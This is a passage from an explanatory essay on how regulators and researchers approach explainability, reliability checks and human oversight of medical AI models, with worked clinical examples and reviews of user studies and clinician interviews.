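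The FDA asks for a summary of the general approach and doesn't require anyone to trace a calculation. It lists "AI/ML techniques" as one possible answer, alongside expert panels and statistical modeling. A deep network that predicts long-term risk from a table of patient data could probably meet the FDA's criteria. But Covington notes that the FDA doesn't directly address how AI products can meet them, so developers can't be sure.

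The previous version of the guidance, from 2022, had stricter disclosure requirements. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) describe those requirements as virtually impossible to meet and expect the change to please companies with complex algorithms. They also ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since poorly tested risk scores can do harm.

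One of the FDA's examples shows where a network might still fail. A program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, but the program fails for three reasons. Doctors can't tell which parts of the record it considers. They don't know enough about the data, such as the patients' breast density and ethnicity, to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. They also aren't told the key variables behind each recommendation.

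A developer could address the last complaint with a SHAP chart, but a network and an additive model can have identical charts even when their predictions respond differently to treatment. A deep network might therefore satisfy the FDA even though the doctor still can't see the interaction behind its prediction.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most medical AI. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is the case for the vast majority, including decision-support software.

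Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard or override its output.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. It does not give this right to a patient whose doctor consults an ordinary diagnostic device.

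Abgrall and colleagues point out that the Act requires documentation and information, but does not specify how explainable a system has to be or require a particular explanation method. An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, requires organizations to inform people about automated decisions, but experts disagree about whether that amounts to a right to an explanation.

The transparency and oversight rules do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them just before an August deadline. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such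 as medical devices.

The medical device industry had hoped for more than a delay. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that industrial AI received an exemption from the high-risk rules but medical devices did not. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that a separate European Commission proposal, published in December 2025, would apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

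### Does a clinician have to follow the grounds for a decision?

Neither the FDA nor the EU requires that a clinician be able to follow how a network reached its prediction. Some people think regulators should require this, because the clinician is responsible for the outcome. Abgrall and colleagues, who present both sides, compare a model to a colleague who gives a second opinion. A doctor can ask the colleague for reasons and knows roughly how the colleague thinks. If nobody can explain why a model recommends an operation, the patient's consent is less informed, and control over the decision may shift from the patient and doctor to the software.

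A model's accuracy may also hide bad grounds for its predictions. Abgrall and colleagues describe networks that detected covid-19 pneumonia in chest images partly from irrelevant details, such as the patient's position or the letter "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray. Such a network can perform well in the hospitals that supplied its images and fail elsewhere.

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that evidence of a model's accuracy and reliability should count for more than an explanation, because medical theories are often too uncertain to justify a treatment on their own. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is not settled.

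Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations of single predictions give false comfort. A heat map does not show what in the highlighted area influenced the prediction, so a doctor will tend to assume that the reason was sensible. The three researchers recommend thorough testing instead, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults. Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, similarly distinguish trust, which rests on a feeling of understanding, from reliance, which can rest on consistent performance alone.

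Hospitals already use some models on this basis. One predicts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery, and Abgrall and colleagues note that its output has no straightforward physiological explanation. They also cite a study in which members of the public valued accuracy over explainability in medical decisions, such as diagnosing a stroke, but cared more about explanations in criminal justice.

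The comparison with drugs is imperfect because regulators usually require randomized trials before doctors can prescribe a new drug, while the evidence for COMPOSER comes from comparing periods before and after its launch. A model's accuracy can also depend on how a hospital measures and treats its patients, as the asthma pattern showed, whereas a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital. London's supporters can answer that these differences are reasons to demand better tests rather than explanations.

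Doctors also use knowledge of mechanisms to treat patients whom the trials did not cover. For example, they know that low potassium makes the heart more sensitive to digoxin, so they can anticipate danger when a patient taking the drug has low potassium. Reasoning from mechanisms can also mislead them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, as doctors expected, but more patients died on them than on a placebo.

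A model's average accuracy in testing is a poor guide to its accuracy for an unusual patient. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 2,000 patients. Ten percent have severely low potassium, 5 percent take a full dose of digoxin and 10 percent have very low magnesium, all independently. About ten patients will have both low potassium and the full dose, and only about one will have all three. There is a 37 percent chance that the test will include no patient with all three. The more inputs an interaction involves, the fewer patients there are to test it on, so the model's accuracy is least certain for the patients whose predictions depend most on interactions.

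An explanation of a single prediction is a poor safeguard, because common explanation methods leave out interactions between inputs and clinicians have mostly failed to catch errors with them. Good average accuracy does not justify relying on a model for every patient either. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly argues that understandable output encourages clinicians to try a model, but that the decision to deploy it should depend on evidence that it is reliable overall and in subgroups, and that its predictions become less certain when patients differ from those in its training data.

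### Checks that do not need the model's reasoning

The simplest check is whether the model's inputs are correct. If blood cells burst in the sample tube, potassium leaks out of them, and the laboratory may report a normal value for a patient who has too little. For a patient with severely low potassium, this error lowers the arrhythmia network's estimate from 7.6 to 4.7 percent if the patient takes no digoxin, but from 50 to 7.6 percent if the patient also takes the full dose. Interactions make some input errors much more dangerous in this way. A doctor who knows which inputs the model uses and what values it received can catch this error by repeating the blood test, without understanding the network's hidden units.

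The doctor can also ask whether the patient resembles those in the model's training and test data. A model tested on adults may be wrong for a child, and one tested on surgical patients may be wrong for someone in labor. Checking the inputs one at a time is not enough, since each value can be ordinary while the combination is new. Software can compare whole records and warn when one is unfamiliar. COMPOSER, for example, labels a patient "indeterminate" instead of giving a score if the data differ too much from its training examples.

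Hospitals need to test a model on their own patients as well, which no clinician can do at the bedside. Take the earlier network that learned from closely monitored patients and therefore predicts a risk of only 11.9 percent for severely low potassium with a full dose of digoxin. At a hospital without such monitoring, the true risk is 50 percent, while the other predictions are correct. In a test on 2,000 patients, with potassium and digoxin use as before, the hospital would expect these results:

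| Patients | Number | Predicted arrhythmias | Actual arrhythmias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither risk factor | 1,710 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Severely low potassium only | 190 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| Full dose of digoxin only | 90 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Both | 10 | 1.2 | 5 |
| All | 2,000 | 133.4 | 137.2 |

The totals are close. One of the measures Kelly recommends, the expected calibration error, also looks excellent. It sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and averages the errors:

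error = Σ (patients in group / all patients) · |observed risk − predicted risk|

Only the last group contributes, so the error is (10/2,000) × |0.50 − 0.119| = 0.0019, or about 0.2 percentage points. The hospital can find the fault by looking separately at patients who have both risk factors. Kelly recommends testing subgroups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or type of illness, but acknowledges that groups defined by several characteristics may be too small to analyze.

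A measure of uncertainty can help with individual patients, but it is easy to confuse with the predicted risk. A predicted risk of 50 percent may be based on thousands of similar patients, half of whom had an arrhythmia, while a prediction of 5 percent may be little more than a guess. One way to distinguish these cases is to train several networks on different samples of the data and see how much their predictions differ. However, the networks can all make the same wrong prediction if all the data have the same fault.

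Evidence that the model did not use, such as a physical examination or a new scan, is a better check on a prediction than the numbers already in the chart. In earlier testing, about one in five of COMPOSER's sepsis alarms was correct, so the odds of sepsis after an alarm were 1 to 4. Suppose a doctor notices a sign that is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in the other patients who set off the alarm. The odds rise to 1 to 1, or a probability of 50 percent. If the doctor instead points to an abnormal heart rate, the probability should rise much less, if at all, because the network already uses heart rate as an input.

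### Showing how the model did on similar cases

Software could do some of this checking by reporting how often the model was right for similar patients. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 US adults recruited online. The participants judged whether each of 40 people from California earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and working hours. A model made of many decision trees gave them advice that was correct for 32 of the 40.

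To find where this model tended to fail, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict its mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and the researchers calculated the model's accuracy in each. Some participants saw this figure, presented as the AI's accuracy for similar individuals. Others saw the prediction alone, the prediction after learning that the model was 80 percent accurate overall, or the prediction with the model's confidence in it.

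The researchers chose the cases so that half of the model's eight errors came with a low reliability figure and half with a misleadingly high one. The last two columns compare participants' odds of following wrong advice with the odds for those who saw only the prediction.

| Information shown | Correct decisions | Odds of following wrong advice, low figure | Odds of following wrong advice, high figure |
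|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| With the model's confidence | 82.5% | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Participants who saw the model's accuracy on similar cases or its confidence did significantly better than those who had no AI, but those who saw only its overall accuracy did not. This is probably because overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it doesn't help anyone decide which predictions to doubt.

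The more specific figures also did harm, because people followed the model's wrong advice more often when the figure was high than when they saw no figure. This effect was smaller for accuracy on similar cases than for confidence, but the difference was not significant. How much such a figure would help in a hospital therefore depends on what share of the model's errors it flags, which the researchers had fixed at half in this study.

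*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to recommend showing physicians how a system performed on similar past cases. It describes this information as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results do not support that description well, because people were more likely to follow confident errors when they saw the system's accuracy on similar cases than when they saw only the prediction.

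None of the participants were clinicians, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right, which rarely happens in a hospital. The people without AI took part in a separate batch, so the researchers did not assign them at random. Participants who saw the more specific figures made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI any better.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also compared probabilities with written explanations, in an experiment with abstract puzzles. People recovered from 37.5 percent of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its predicted probability, and from 16.2 percent when they saw an explanation from a language model. But with probabilities, they also accepted fewer of its correct answers, 75.8 percent compared with 84.2 percent. Neither the probability nor the explanation clearly improved overall accuracy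 over the AI's answer alone.

In a clinical version, someone has to decide which patients count as similar. If the software groups patients only by potassium, it mixes those on digoxin with many more who are not, and reports the same reassuring figure for both. A decision tree trained on the model's mistakes could split the low-potassium patients by digoxin use and find the group in which the network fails. This would reveal the effect of a faulty interaction without anyone having to find the interaction in the network's weights. But the tree would need enough past patients with both risk factors, and a test on 2,000 patients would include only about ten.

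Some researchers want information of this kind to replace explanations. Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that physicians need calibrated confidence scores, warnings about unfamiliar patients and relevant reference cases. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, argue that heat maps and Shapley values give physicians nothing they can verify. Their method retrieves example images so that a radiologist can judge whether the patient's X-ray looks like them.

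### What clinicians ask for

Much of the research on what clinicians want concerns tools they have never used with patients. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of 16 papers from 2020 to 2024, found that most of the systems were prototypes or were not yet in use on the wards. One exception is CARES-ML, a machine-learning model that Singapore General Hospital has used since 2023 to predict which surgical patients will die within 30 days or need more than 24 hours of intensive care.

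Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and doctors who had used CARES-ML. They found it promising for ambiguous cases but thought it added little in routine ones. Many of their complaints were practical. The hospital had not made clear what to do with a score or who should act on it, training was inconsistent, and the display was fragmented. They also trusted the model less because they could not see enough about its inputs and there was little evidence that using it improved patients' outcomes.

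A hospital could address both reasons for distrust without explaining how the model reaches a score, by listing the inputs and their values beside each score and by running a trial. The interviews took place at a single hospital, so staff elsewhere might have different priorities.

Dutch clinicians gave similar answers. Mingels (2026) reanalyzed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use a prediction and what to do next, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also learned about a system by experimenting with it, which is a reason to let them try altered inputs before they use it with patients.

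In *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on the utility of chronic postsurgical pain prediction profiles*, staff were skeptical of a tool that predicts lasting pain after surgery, and evidence of its accuracy in different settings and patient groups seemed crucial to their trust. They also worried that a hospital could refuse someone an operation because of a high predicted risk. Accuracy alone would not settle that worry, because a correct prediction of pain does not show that the patient would be better off without surgery.

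The Dutch clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, yet they reported little legal or organizational support for handling uncertain or wrong predictions. A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert needs to know whom to call and whether the hospital will support them if they override it.
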